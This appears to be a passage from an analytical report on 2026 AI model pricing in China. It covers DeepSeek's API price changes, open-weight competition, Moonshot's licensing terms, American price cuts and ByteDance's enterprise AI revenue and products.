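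These figures come from a leaked transcript. *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* (李 and 温, 2026) reports that an institutional investor in DeepSeek confirmed the transcript as genuine. The full text, 虎嗅网's *来自微信群的“梁文锋谈话实录”（全文）* (2026), carries a warning that software transcribed the recording and that names and numbers may be wrong. Liang was speaking to investors during a funding round, so he had reason to make the business sound profitable.

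Even by Liang's account, DeepSeek as a whole was not yet covering its costs. He said annualised revenue of $1 billion would pay for everything, including research.

### How open weights cap prices

Publishing a model's weights limits what its developer can charge, because other hosts can sell the model without paying for the research behind it. If the developer charges far more than the cost of serving, a host can undercut it and still make a profit. Further competition pushes the price towards the serving cost of the most efficient companies.

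Liang told investors that if DeepSeek took a hundredfold profit, another host could settle for twentyfold and take its customers. At a sixfold profit, he believed, other hosts could not make money because their costs were higher.

Other hosts' prices suggest that he overestimated DeepSeek's lead. On 12 August, before DeepSeek raised its prices, the hosting company Doubleword was selling the new V4-Flash for about a third less than DeepSeek, and for even less to customers willing to wait up to a day. OpenRouter's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0423* lists early-December prices for the April version, which has the same size and design.

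| Seller | Version | Fresh input, per million | Output, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, early August | July | $0.14 | $0.28 |
| Doubleword, immediate service, August | July | $0.09 | $0.18 |
| Doubleword, overnight service, August | July | $0.05 | $0.09 |
| Cheapest regular price on OpenRouter, December | April | $0.07 | $0.14 |
| Cheapest promotion on OpenRouter, December | April | $0.028 | $0.056 |

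The December prices are weaker evidence about August because hosts had had months to improve their software, and two were offering 80% off, possibly at a loss. But several companies with no research costs to recover on this model charged well under 28 cents, so DeepSeek's August price is unlikely to have been below the cost of serving.

DeepSeek's lead was clearer in cached input, for which it charged $0.0028 per million tokens in August. The lowest regular price in December was five times as high. Liang's claim that others couldn't match his costs fits the prices for cached input better than it fits the other prices.

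Lv (2026) argues in *China's AI Giants Embrace Open Weights, Putting Pressure on Closed-Source Rivals* that companies that keep their models closed are likely to lose pricing power as open models catch up, and may also lose developers and revenue. A cheap open model limits the price of a closed one only if it can do the same job and enough hosts have the chips to run it.

### Moonshot's attempt to escape the cap

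Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 in July but restricted who could resell it. Its previous licence, for Kimi K2, only required very large commercial users to display the model's name (Willison, 2026). The new licence, on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* page on Hugging Face, requires a company to get a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if it runs a model-as-a-service business and its group revenue exceeds $20 million in any 12 consecutive months. Internal use is exempt, as is use through Moonshot's own products or its certified partners.

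The threshold counts the whole group's revenue, whatever share of it comes from K3. 虎嗅网's *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026) gives the example of a start-up that earns $19 million a year entirely from selling access to models. That start-up needs no agreement, while a cloud company with $10 billion in revenue may need one as soon as it has its first K3 customer.

Interconnected's *Kimi's tightrope* calls the threshold "comically low" and argues that almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it. That is less true of specialist hosts in China. SiliconFlow, the country's largest independent seller of tokens, had revenue of about $7.7 million in 2025, according to 虎嗅网. In China the clause mainly affects the big clouds, including ByteDance's Volcano Engine.

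Moonshot was in early talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google in August and sought up to 30% of their revenue from K3 services, according to a Reuters report cited in Global Times' *US cloud giants in talks to host China’s Kimi K3* (2026). 中国新闻周刊's *杨植麟，要跟美国巨头“算账* (2026) points out that Moonshot's share depends on what the percentage applies to. If a customer spends $100 on K3 and the cloud provider spends $60 on computing, 30% of the full amount is $30, but 30% of the remaining $40 is only $12.

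Either arrangement would raise the lowest price at which a large cloud could profitably sell K3, and would give Moonshot some of the money. Moonshot already has commercial agreements with the US cloud company DigitalOcean and with Chinasoft International, but by late August there was no sign that licensing had brought in significant revenue. Moonshot's bargaining power also depends on K3 staying ahead of rival models. DeepSeek and Zhipu still release models under the MIT licence, so a cloud that dislikes Moonshot's terms can offer theirs instead.

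### Were companies selling below cost?

DeepSeek doesn't appear to be selling at a loss to win customers. The evidence on costs suggests it isn't, and Liang told investors that raising prices by half, doubling them or cutting them further would make little difference to use. A company that believes this has little reason to lose money on each token in the hope of selling more. Semafor read the August launch as an attempt to gain market share, but a low price can draw customers from rivals and still cover the cost of serving them.

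Temporary promotions, such as Alibaba's 80% discount on Qwen3.7-Max in June, are more likely to be priced below cost. Alibaba hasn't published what that model costs to serve, so this is only a possibility. Large cloud companies may also accept thin profits on models because a customer that comes for a model may go on to buy storage, databases and security, as 中国新闻周刊 notes. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent can also fund AI from their older businesses.

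DeepSeek had no such business, but it raised more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion) in its first outside funding round, according to 腾讯科技's *4小时、118个回答，梁文锋内部交流回应一切*. Liang put in 20 billion yuan himself and Tencent 10 billion. That much money can pay for years of research without recovering the cost from customers, so DeepSeek could set prices based only on its serving costs.

### Did American models do part of the work?

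US critics offer another explanation, that Chinese companies saved money by training on the outputs of American models. In this technique, called distillation, a developer collects a stronger model's answers and trains a weaker model to produce similar ones. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing this on an "industrial scale", The Next Web reported.

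Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competitors. DeepSeek openly distills its own models. For V4, it trained separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single model to learn from all of them. The US accusation concerns the distillation of other companies' models.

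In talks with the US in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique, Reuters reported in November. One US official told Reuters that the US government saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

Shao and Graylin (2026) answered similar charges in *Has the AI race shifted from U.S. vs China* a month before the agencies made theirs. They argue that US limits on chip exports forced Chinese developers to design more efficient models, and that open weights let them leave much of the work of running the models to foreign cloud providers. *DeepSeek-V4* documents large savings in computation, which supports the first point, but it doesn't show whether DeepSeek also trained on the outputs of American models.

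Distillation can make a model cheaper to develop, but it wouldn't change the chip time V4-Flash needs per token. It could still lower prices indirectly if training on the outputs of American models helped make a small model good enough to replace a large one. Independent hosts could offer V4-Flash cheaply whether or not it was distilled, because they pay for none of its training.

### Subsidies and the campaign against involution

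The Chinese government subsidises the AI industry's purchases of computing and energy. It has also warned technology companies against "involution", or *neijuan*, meaning competition so intense that it destroys everyone's profits. Such price wars have already driven down the prices of solar panels and electric cars. Experts cited by Semafor say the subsidies contribute to the price cutting the government warns against by keeping unprofitable companies solvent. Price wars normally ease when the weakest sellers run out of money, and subsidies can delay that.

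The subsidy argument is plausible, but it explains little about V4-Flash's price. Semafor puts no figure on the subsidies. Cheap energy alone would not lower the cost of a token much, because electricity is a small part of it. Support for buying chips could matter more. However, OpenRouter's hosts for the April version include the American company DeepInfra and the Canadian company Cohere, and none charged more than 56 cents per million output tokens, so prices in this range do not seem to depend on Chinese subsidies.

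State investment in DeepSeek was also smaller than some reports imply. Semafor calls Beijing "a significant investor", but the national AI fund put 1 billion yuan into a funding round of more than 50 billion. At the agreed valuation, that would buy about 0.25% of the company. The investment may still bring DeepSeek political backing, but it paid for very little of the company's research.

Since 1998, China's Price Law has forbidden companies to sell below cost in order to drive out competitors. If Liang's figures are right, the law would be hard to use against DeepSeek, because its prices were well above its serving costs. To show that DeepSeek sold below cost, a regulator would have to count research as part of the cost of each token and decide how many years of sales to spread it over.

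Not every unprofitable company cut its prices. Zhipu raised its API prices by 83% in the first quarter of 2026 despite heavy losses, and use of the API still grew by 400%, according to 虎嗅网.

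## Did the low prices last?

DeepSeek kept its lowest prices until 17 August 2026, when it raised the output price of V4-Flash from 2 yuan per million tokens to 9 yuan during Chinese working hours and 4.5 yuan at other times. It reversed part of the increase on 10 September, when it replaced V4-Flash with a model that is cheaper to run. There was no sign of another change by late November. American companies cut prices over the same months. By late September, the programming job priced earlier in this report cost less on OpenAI's Luna than on DeepSeek's cheapest model.

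### From a surcharge to a general increase

DeepSeek's first plan, announced on 29 June, was fairly modest. Output would have cost 4 yuan per million tokens on V4-Flash and 12 yuan on V4-Pro during peak hours, with off-peak prices unchanged. In its email to customers, which Jiang saw, DeepSeek said it wanted to distribute its resources better and make the service more stable.

DeepSeek released the new V4-Flash on 31 July without applying the surcharge. karozieminski (2026), in *DeepSeek V4 pricing, verified*, checked the official price page on the evening of 5 August and found that the surcharge was still only planned, with no start date. China Daily's *DeepSeek to increase prices for AI services* (2026) reported a day later, probably in error, that it already applied.

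The same China Daily article reported that DeepSeek had warned customers on 6 August that it would soon raise all its API prices, "with a relatively large increase expected", and told them to plan their usage accordingly. DeepSeek published the new prices on 13 August, together with the official version of V4-Pro. The increases took effect at midnight Beijing time on 17 August.

The table gives prices in yuan per million tokens. The new prices come from 中国证券报's *DeepSeek API服务，8月17日起调价* (2026). The example job is the same as earlier, with 10 million cached input tokens, 2 million fresh input tokens and 0.5 million output tokens.

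| | Before 17 August | Off-peak from 17 August | Peak from 17 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| **V4-Flash** | | | |
| Cached input | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Fresh input | 1 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Output | 2 | 4.5 | 9 |
| Example job | 3.20 | 5.75 | 11.50 |
| **V4-Pro** | | | |
| Cached input | 0.025 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Fresh input | 3 | 4.5 | 9 |
| Output | 6 | 13.5 | 27 |
| Example job | 9.25 | 17.25 | 34.50 |

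Peak hours ran from 9am to noon and from 2pm to 6pm Beijing time. Even the new off-peak output prices were higher than the peak output prices DeepSeek had planned in June.

DeepSeek softened the terms within a week. From Sunday 23 August it charged off-peak prices all weekend, according to 金融界's *DeepSeek周末半价优惠，梁文锋再次出招* (2026). That cut peak hours from 49 a week to 35.

In New York, the peak hours fall between 9pm and midnight and between 2am and 6am. American companies that used DeepSeek during their own working day would have escaped the June surcharge, but in August they had to pay the higher off-peak prices. Prices also rose slightly more in dollars than in yuan. Rai (2026), in *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times*, reported that V4-Flash's peak output price rose from $0.28 to $1.32, or 4.7 times the old price, compared with 4.5 times in yuan. DeepSeek had evidently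 updated the exchange rate it used to set its dollar prices.

### Who paid most?

Headlines put the increase at up to 1,100%, as in Caixin's *Tech Brief (Aug. 14)* (2026). That figure applies only to cached input on V4-Pro at peak times, where the price rose from 0.025 yuan to 0.30 yuan, or 12 times the old price. The price of fresh input on V4-Pro rose to 3 times its old level, and the price of output to 4.5 times. The example job, which uses all three, cost 3.7 times as much at peak and 1.9 times as much off-peak.

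Costs rose most for customers who relied on cached input. When an AI agent works on the same code for hours, cached tokens can far outnumber other tokens. If the example job had used 100 million cached tokens instead of 10 million, it would have cost 11.50 yuan on V4-Pro before the increase and 61.50 yuan at peak rates afterwards, more than five times as much. Cached input's share of the bill would have risen from 22% to 49%.

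The old price of cached input on V4-Pro was unusually low. In April, DeepSeek had cut it to a tenth of its previous level, on top of the 75% discount that it later made permanent. This left cached input only 25% more expensive on V4-Pro than on V4-Flash, although V4-Pro uses nearly four times as many parameters per token. After 17 August, V4-Pro cost exactly three times as much as V4-Flash for every type of token.

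*DeepSeek宣布API涨价，8月17日起峰值价格最高涨至27元* describes the increases for cached input as relatively small. They were small in yuan, but they were the largest percentage increases on both models. Reusing text still saved money, since cached input cost a thirtieth as much as fresh input.

People who used DeepSeek's free app and website were unaffected.

### Why did DeepSeek raise its prices?

DeepSeek wrote in its change log that it was introducing peak pricing to allocate resources more sensibly, and it encouraged customers to move work to quieter hours. 金融界's *DeepSeek宣布大幅降价* (2026) explains that if everyone sends work during the day, a provider has to own enough chips for the busiest hour. A lower night price moves work that can wait to hours when many of those chips would otherwise sit idle.

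This explains why peak prices are higher than off-peak prices, but not why DeepSeek also more than doubled the price of output at night and on weekends, when it wanted more customers.

A general shortage of computing power could explain that. On 15 August APIYI (2026), which resells access to models, told its customers that it would charge DeepSeek's peak prices around the clock. It said that DeepSeek's own service could not always meet demand, and that it covered the gap through more expensive routes at Alibaba Cloud and BytePlus, ByteDance's cloud business outside China. APIYI was justifying its own price increase, so its account needs some caution. But a shortage at DeepSeek is plausible, because V4-Flash had just become the most-used model on OpenRouter. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek不再白菜价*, quotes users who hoped that Huawei's new Ascend chips would arrive soon so that DeepSeek could cut its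 prices again.

The models had also improved, so customers may be willing to pay more for them. The official V4-Pro scored 53 on Artificial Analysis' index, up from 44 for the preview, and V4-Flash had made a similar gain in July. But V4-Pro scored only three points more than V4-Flash and cost three times as much. Some developers told 刘 that they weren't willing to pay more for V4-Pro, which they said now cost as much as similar models and was poor value at peak times.

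But better training did not make V4-Flash more expensive to run. DeepSeek had kept the model's design and size, so each token needed about as much computing in late August as in early August. Unless chips had become more expensive, most of the extra revenue per token was profit.

DeepSeek had reason to want that profit. According to Rai, it was raising a large amount of money and had begun preparing for a stock market listing. Its founder, Liang, said in May that DeepSeek was not yet covering all its costs and that doubling prices would barely change how much customers used. If he was right, raising prices across the board would do little to relieve a chip shortage but would bring in much more money.

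DeepSeek therefore seems most likely to have raised its off-peak prices because it needed income, and to have added the extra charge at peak times because of the shortage. It has not confirmed that it needed the income. It had not publicly responded to reports of a second funding round, which 刘 put at 50 billion yuan, or of a planned listing in Shanghai.

### Did other hosts undercut DeepSeek?

V4-Flash's weights were public, so DeepSeek's customers could run it through another host. The example job now cost $0.84 off-peak and $1.68 at peak on DeepSeek, compared with about $0.47 on Doubleword, the hosting company that had undercut DeepSeek before the increase. But Doubleword mainly sold overnight processing and had limited capacity for immediate answers.

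Some customers could run models on their own hardware, without a host. The owner of an AI-themed bar in Beijing ran V4-Flash on two Nvidia workstations and let drinkers use it for free, according to B360's *Chinese AI drives price competition among US labs* (2026), an AFP report.

Other sellers raised their prices along with DeepSeek. SiliconFlow moved to $0.22 for fresh input and $0.66 for output, the same as DeepSeek's off-peak prices. Yotta Labs' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash Pricing* (2026) lists the company's own flat prices for V4-Flash as $0.33 and $0.99, halfway between DeepSeek's off-peak and peak prices. Open weights limited what DeepSeek could charge only where a host had spare chips and wanted more customers. A host that was already busy could earn more by matching the new price.

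### American companies cut theirs

DeepSeek's low prices had led to talk of a "death zone", Rai reported, in which more expensive or less capable models could not survive. By the time DeepSeek raised them, several American companies had already moved the other way:

- OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% on 30 July, which took output from $6 per million tokens to $1.20. It also cut GPT-5.6 Terra by 20%.
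- Anthropic priced Claude Opus 5 at half as much as Fable 5, its strongest model, or $25 per million output tokens.
- Anthropic also dropped a planned price increase for Claude Sonnet 5, according to Liu (2026), in *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices*, and kept output at $10.
- Elon Musk's xAI cut the prices of some Grok models, and Meta released a low-cost model, Muse Spark 1.2.

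Only the OpenAI and xAI changes were cuts to existing prices. The deepest cut was to Luna, a lightweight model that competed directly with V4-Flash. Anthropic charged $25 for Opus 5, the same price as Claude Opus 4.8, though Opus 5 was a better model. Anthropic was still charging $50 for Fable 5 in mid-August.

Liu and AFP attribute the American moves to Chinese competition. That is plausible, since eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter in August were Chinese. Customers still spent more on American models, and Chinese models took the largest share of spending in only seven of nearly 30 categories of work. Jack Gold, a technology analyst, told AFP that business customers were also pushing back against AI bills that could reach twice an employee's salary. He hesitated to call the result a price war, saying "we're not quite there yet". He added that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing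 to go public and needed to start showing a profit.

The two sets of changes nearly closed the price gap at the cheap end of the market. In early August the example job cost $0.45 on V4-Flash and $1.20 on Luna. After 17 August the job cost $0.84 on V4-Flash off-peak, still less than on Luna, but $1.68 at peak. A customer who spread such jobs evenly over the week would have paid an average of about $1.02 per job on V4-Flash, 15% less than on Luna.

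### DeepSeek's partial retreat in September

DeepSeek cut its prices again less than a month later. On 10 September it released V4.1-Flash and charged the following, in yuan per million tokens:

| | Off-peak | Peak | Change from August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input | 0.02 | 0.04 | −60% |
| Fresh input | 1 | 2 | −33% |
| Output | 4 | 8 | −11% |

第一财经's *DeepSeek官宣降价，最高降幅60%* (2026) calls DeepSeek's price cut a partial reversal of the August increase. Off-peak input was back at its early August price, but output cost twice as much.

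The saving depended on how much of each type of token a customer used. One developer told 第一财经 that the cost of an agent's work might fall by about 40%. 金融界 calculated a saving of only 18% for a task with 800,000 cached tokens, 200,000 fresh tokens and 200,000 output tokens, because output made up most of the bill. The cost of the example job fell by 27% off-peak, from 5.75 yuan to 4.20 yuan, but was still 31% higher than in early August.

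In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, DeepSeek attributed the lower prices to the new model's design, and the size of each cut supports this. The price of cached input fell the most, and cached input now takes up far less memory and disk space. The model also uses fewer parameters than V4-Flash to read a token but more to write one, which left less room to cut the price of output. Customers also got a better model. Artificial Analysis scored V4.1-Flash at 40 and V4-Flash at 35 on a newer version of its index, according to Yotta Labs.

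DeepSeek kept V4-Pro available at the August prices. It had planned to send all V4-Pro requests to V4.1-Flash from 14 September and bill them at the lower prices, as TechNode's *DeepSeek formally launches V4.1 Flash, routes V4 Pro requests to Flash* (2026) reported, but it dropped the plan before that date.

### Prices through the autumn

OpenAI undercut DeepSeek again on 22 September with GPT-6 Luna, which cost $0.01 per million tokens for cached input, $0.10 for fresh input and $0.50 for output. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts* (Franzen, 2026) lists DeepSeek's dollar prices for V4.1-Flash as $0.003, $0.15 and $0.60 off-peak, and double that at peak. The table shows what the example job cost on each company's low-priced model.

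| Period | DeepSeek, off-peak | DeepSeek, peak | OpenAI Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 16 August | $0.45 | $0.45 | $1.20 |
| 17 August to 10 September | $0.84 | $1.68 | $1.20 |
| From 22 September | $0.63 | $1.26 | $0.55 |

DeepSeek remained cheaper for agents with very long histories. With the same amounts of fresh input and output, V4.1-Flash cost less than GPT-6 Luna once a job used more than about 21 million cached tokens off-peak, or about 190 million at peak.

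DeepSeek then kept its prices the same. It updated V4.1-Flash on 17 October without charging more, and its list of announcements up to 13 November includes no new prices. On 26 November OpenRouter listed the October version at $0.15 for input and $0.60 for output, the same as DeepSeek's off-peak prices in September, according to overfeed.news' *DeepSeek AI Updates Pricing for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 Amid Official Release* (2026).

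At the end of August, Zhipu was still charging $4.40 per million output tokens for GLM-5.2, the same as at the model's launch in June. In September, Tencent ran a two-week offer on V4.1-Flash in its WorkBuddy and CodeBuddy tools. These examples are too few to show an overall direction for Chinese prices in the autumn. DeepSeek's prices rose steeply in August, fell partway back in September and then stayed level. For users who needed a lot of output, they remained well above where they had been at the start of August.

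The July version of V4-Flash later sold for less than DeepSeek had ever charged for it. On 26 November OpenRouter listed it at $0.06 per million input tokens and $0.18 per million output tokens, compared with DeepSeek's $0.14 and $0.28 in early August. overfeed.news attributes the change to DeepSeek, but DeepSeek had retired the model in September, so the prices must have come from other hosts. The output price had moved between $0.18 and $0.30 three times in the ten days before 26 November.

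## What does ByteDance sell to companies, and what does it earn from it?

ByteDance sells companies its Doubao language models and its Seedance video model by the token. It also sells subscriptions for programmers, seats on its workplace app Lark and, since 25 August 2026, an office agent called Doubao Work. On 30 July it put the annualised revenue of its large-model business at $4 billion. Most of that probably comes from companies, and video may account for nearly half. ByteDance did little to lower the price of its best language models, and in June it launched a new flagship at almost twice the price of the previous one.

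### What the $4 billion counts

ByteDance's AI model business has annualized revenue of $4 billion, a figure the company calculated by scaling its customers' average consumption in July up to a year, according to 财新's *字节跳动调整AI业务架构 大模型业务ARR为40亿美元* (2026). That works out to about $333 million, or 2.3 billion yuan, for July. This is small for ByteDance, whose net profit for the first half of 2026 was $20 billion, according to The Information's *ByteDance’s First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending*.

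Some reports described the figure as if ByteDance had already earned it. Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *ByteDance tops China’s AI revenue at $4bn, folds Lark into Doubao* that the company "now makes about $4bn a year" from AI. Li (2026) was more careful in *ByteDance merges Lark with Doubao after AI revenue hits US$4B run rate*, describing a run rate for the large-model business.

The difference is large because the business was growing so fast. Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud arm, earned only about 1.5 billion yuan from selling access to models in the whole of 2025. It later raised its 2026 target from 10 billion yuan to 15 billion, according to 野生编辑部 (2026), in *豆包40亿美金ARR，照样得面临终极叙事*. The $4 billion is equal to about 27.2 billion yuan, so hitting the higher target would mean earning a little over half of it in 2026. (The target may not cover exactly the same business.)

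ByteDance did not say how much of the $4 billion came from companies and how much from consumers. 野生编辑部 infers that companies paid about nine-tenths of it, partly because the Doubao app took in less than 1 million yuan a day in the first half of the year, mostly from shopping commissions. At that rate the app would bring in about 1% of the total.

But ByteDance began charging for a professional version of the app on 24 June, so July was its first full month of subscriptions. Consumers would have paid a tenth of July's revenue if about 3.3 million of them had bought the cheapest plan, at 68 yuan a month. That is just under 1% of the app's 382 million monthly users, so the estimate that companies paid nine-tenths of the revenue is reasonable but uncertain.

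Seedance was already bringing in more than 1 billion yuan a month, or at least 12 billion yuan a year. If the $4 billion includes all of that revenue, video made up about 44% of the total. DeepSeek's price cuts put no direct pressure on the video business.

Lark's seat fees are probably not in the total. ByteDance reports Lark's growth separately, and a per-employee fee does not depend on consumption.

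### Why rivals' figures don't match

ByteDance also said that its large-model revenue exceeded that of all other Chinese model companies combined. 野生编辑部 collected annualised figures for four of them:

| Company | Annualised revenue, billion yuan | Date | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 27.2 | July | Large-model business, including consumer subscriptions and apparently video |
| Alibaba | More than 8 | May | AI models and applications, computing power and projects for industry and government |
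| Zhipu | About 6.8 | July | API sales and programming subscriptions only |
| DeepSeek | 2.7 to 3.4 | July | About nine-tenths API sales |
| Moonshot | About 2 | June | At least 70% API sales |

The four rivals' figures add up to about 20 billion yuan, so ByteDance's claim holds against them. But the list leaves out Tencent, Baidu and MiniMax, and Alibaba's figure was two months older than ByteDance's. Alibaba was also growing quickly and aimed to reach 30 billion yuan by the end of the year.

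The figures also cover different things. Alibaba's includes computing power and custom projects, which customers can buy without using a Qwen model, while Zhipu's is much narrower. ByteDance's total is four times Zhipu's, but excluding Seedance's 12 billion yuan and consumer revenue, which is up to a tenth of the total, leaves 12 to 15 billion yuan, about twice Zhipu's figure. Some of that may come from other developers' models sold on Volcano Engine.

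### Token volume and market share

Volcano Engine's president, Tan Dai, said in June that Doubao models were processing more than 180 trillion tokens a day, over ten times as many as a year earlier. That was more than China's daily total of 140 trillion in March, but the Doubao figure includes ByteDance's own use and the free Doubao app as well as outside customers.

ByteDance can't have earned much from most of those tokens. Revenue of 27.2 billion yuan a year, spread over 180 trillion tokens a day, comes to about 0.41 yuan per million tokens. Even cached input, the cheapest kind, costs 1.2 yuan per million on ByteDance's flagship model. Token volume is therefore a poor guide to ByteDance's sales, since a popular free app raises it without bringing in money.

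According to the research firm IDC, Volcano Engine had 49.5% of China's public-cloud market for model services, the largest share of any company. 凤凰网科技's *豆包大模型2.1 Pro发布* (2026) reports the figure without saying whether IDC counted tokens or revenue. A company that sells many cheap tokens would have a larger share of tokens than of revenue. The figure also excludes models that companies run on their own servers. ByteDance said more than 1.1 million companies and individuals were using Volcano Engine's model platform.

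### Doubao models by the token

ByteDance launched its flagship language model, Doubao 2.1 Pro, on 23 June. It charged 6 yuan per million tokens for fresh input, 1.2 yuan for cached input and 30 yuan for output. A lighter version, 2.1 Turbo, cost half as much.

The previous flagship, Doubao 2.0 Pro, had cost 3.2 yuan for input and 16 yuan for output, according to token-plan.pages.dev's *豆包 API*. XAIRouter's *Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro* lists cached input at 0.64 yuan. The new model therefore cost 87.5% more for every kind of token. The old prices applied to requests with up to 32,000 tokens of input. If longer requests cost more under the old pricing, customers who sent them saw a smaller increase.

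The table adds the cost of the example programming job used for the other models. Prices are in yuan per million tokens.

| Model | Cached input | Fresh input | Output | Example job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao 2.0 Pro | 0.64 | 3.2 | 16 | 20.80 |
| Doubao 2.1 Pro | 1.2 | 6 | 30 | 39.00 |
| Doubao 2.1 Turbo | 0.6 | 3 | 15 | 19.50 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash, early August | 0.02 | 1 | 2 | 3.20 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, peak, from 17 August | 0.30 | 9 | 27 | 34.50 |

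In early August the job cost 12 times as much on Doubao 2.1 Pro as on V4-Flash. Even after DeepSeek raised its prices, V4-Pro at its most expensive hours was cheaper than ByteDance's flagship. The lighter Turbo cost about 6% less than the old flagship, so customers happy with Turbo's quality could avoid paying more.

ByteDance advertised 2.1 Pro as nearly 80% cheaper to use than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It also reported that more than 60% of developers in a trial preferred 2.1 Pro to Opus 4.6 for programming.

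It also quoted an average cost of 1.96 yuan per million tokens for programming and agent work, according to 张 in *Token调用量增长超10倍！豆包大模型2.1上线，Seedance 2.5预计7月初正式上线*. That is far below the price of fresh input, so it is possible only if customers reuse most of their text. A mix of about 89% cached input, 10% fresh input and 1% output would give that average. The example job, with 80% cached input and 4% output, costs 3.12 yuan per million.

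On the same day, ByteDance introduced Doubao-Seed-Evolving, a version it updates two to four times a month without customers having to change their software. By autumn the reseller CometAPI was listing a Doubao-Seed-2.2-Pro, so 2.1 Pro may no longer be the flagship.

### Video by the token

Seedance turns text, images or existing footage into video. Volcano Engine also charges for it by the token. In March ByteDance priced Seedance 2.0 at 46 yuan per million tokens, or 28 yuan when the customer supplies a video to edit. A 15-second clip takes about 309,000 tokens, according to TechNode's *ByteDance’s Seedance 2.0 video model costs about $0.14 per second* (2026). Generating one from scratch therefore costs about 14 yuan, or nearly 1 yuan a second.

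The Mini version halved the price per token in June, but the next full model, Seedance 2.5, raised it. Seedance 2.5 can produce 30 seconds of video in one go, and Volcano Engine charges about 1.5 times as much per token for it as for 2.0, according to APIYI's *Seedance 2.5 moves to its own SeeDance25 group* (2026). That increase would bring the 46 yuan price to about 69 yuan per million tokens.

### Subscriptions, seats and credits

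ByteDance's Coding Plan gives programmers a monthly allowance of requests. token-plan.pages.dev lists a Lite plan at 40 yuan a month for up to 18,000 requests and a Pro plan at 200 yuan for up to 90,000. Subscribers can also choose models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu. New subscribers could get their first two months for about a quarter of the list price, though places were limited.

A subscriber who used the whole allowance would pay about 0.002 yuan per request. At 2.1 Pro's API price, that would buy fewer than 2,000 tokens of cached input and no output. ByteDance therefore sets five-hour and weekly limits, and lets subscribers use the plan only inside programming tools.

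A separate subscription, Agent Plan, adds web search, memory and tools for making images and video, according to BestHub's *ByteDance’s Agent Plan Enhances Hermes Agent and Claude Code*.

The professional version of the Doubao app is for individuals, but much of what it does is office work, such as writing documents, filling in spreadsheets and operating the user's computer. It costs 68, 200 or 500 yuan a month, according to 龙's *豆包正式推出收费版，三档定价、最高一年6000元，贵不贵？*. The cheapest tier allows at least five times as much use as the free version, and the other two allow four and ten times as much as the cheapest. Students pay 38 yuan.

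According to 王's *字节跳动重组AI业务线*, annualised revenue from Lark, which ByteDance sells by the seat, more than doubled in the year to the second quarter of 2026, its fastest growth yet. More than 90% of Lark's new customers bought its AI products when they first bought Lark.

By late July ByteDance was testing an enterprise version of Doubao with some Lark customers. It could answer questions from a company's documents and work in Lark's chats, spreadsheets and meetings, with controls over who could see what. Its successor, Doubao Work, went on general sale on 25 August. In September ByteDance added agents that belong to a team and have their own identity, permissions and memory.

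Companies pay for these "AI colleagues" by use. The colleagues draw on a pool of AI credits that Lark and Doubao Work share, and an administrator can set a monthly limit, according to *豆包AI同事怎么计费的，企业一年用下来贵不贵？* (数码基础课, 2026). The article is labelled as AI-written, but it cites information that Lark's help centre published in November. A team of ten might share one or two AI colleagues, and customers can try the service free for 14 days.

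### Price changes from June to December

| Date (2026) | Product | What ByteDance did |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 30 June | Coding Plan | Temporarily charged less of the allowance for requests to DeepSeek V4-Pro, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.2 |
| 15 June | Seedance 2.0 Mini | Added a video model at half the standard price |
| 23 June | Doubao 2.1 Pro | Launched a flagship at 87.5% above the old one's price |
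| 23 June | Doubao 2.1 Turbo | Launched a lighter model at about 6% below the old flagship's price |
| 24 June | Doubao app | Introduced paid plans at 68, 200 and 500 yuan a month |
| By 30 August | Seedance 2.5 | Set a token rate about 1.5 times that of Seedance 2.0 |
| 21 September | Older Doubao models | Withdrew several, including Doubao 1.5 Pro |
| By November | AI colleagues | Began charging through shared credits |
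| 24 November | Doubao 2.0 Code | Withdrew a programming model priced at 3.2 yuan for input and 16 yuan for output |

*Volcengine Models* (2026), an independent catalogue by LLM Reference, records the two withdrawals. It lists Doubao 1.5 Pro's input price as $0.118 per million tokens, or about 0.8 yuan, the price ByteDance charged for Doubao Pro when it joined the 2024 price war. Withdrawing a cheap model can raise a customer's bill even if no listed price changes. However, the catalogue still listed an older Lite model at the same input price in late November.

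ByteDance added cheaper options for customers who could manage with less, and charged more for its best language and video models. None of these changes permanently lowered the price of an existing model.

### The July reorganisation

ByteDance split Lark's staff between Doubao and Volcano Engine on 30 July. The product team joined Doubao's, and Lark's head, Xie Xin, now reports to Doubao's head, Zhao Qi. The marketing, sales and customer service staff joined Volcano Engine's in the Creativity Service Platform, a new unit under Tan Dai. The unit sells both model access and workplace software, according to 杨 (2026) in *字节跳动To B战略升级*. Lark's existing products stayed on sale.

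On 24 August ByteDance also moved the teams behind TRAE, its programming tool, and Coze, its tool for building agents, closer to Doubao. Doubao Work came out the next day.

ByteDance's chief executive, Liang Rubo, explained the changes at Lark's annual conference on 15 September. He said agents had become good enough for practical use at the end of 2025. In his view, they had to cooperate with people and other agents to be useful at work, and they depended heavily on the underlying model. He concluded that ByteDance should develop the agent, the model and the workplace software together. Doubao would provide the agent, Volcano Engine the models and computing, and Lark the software.

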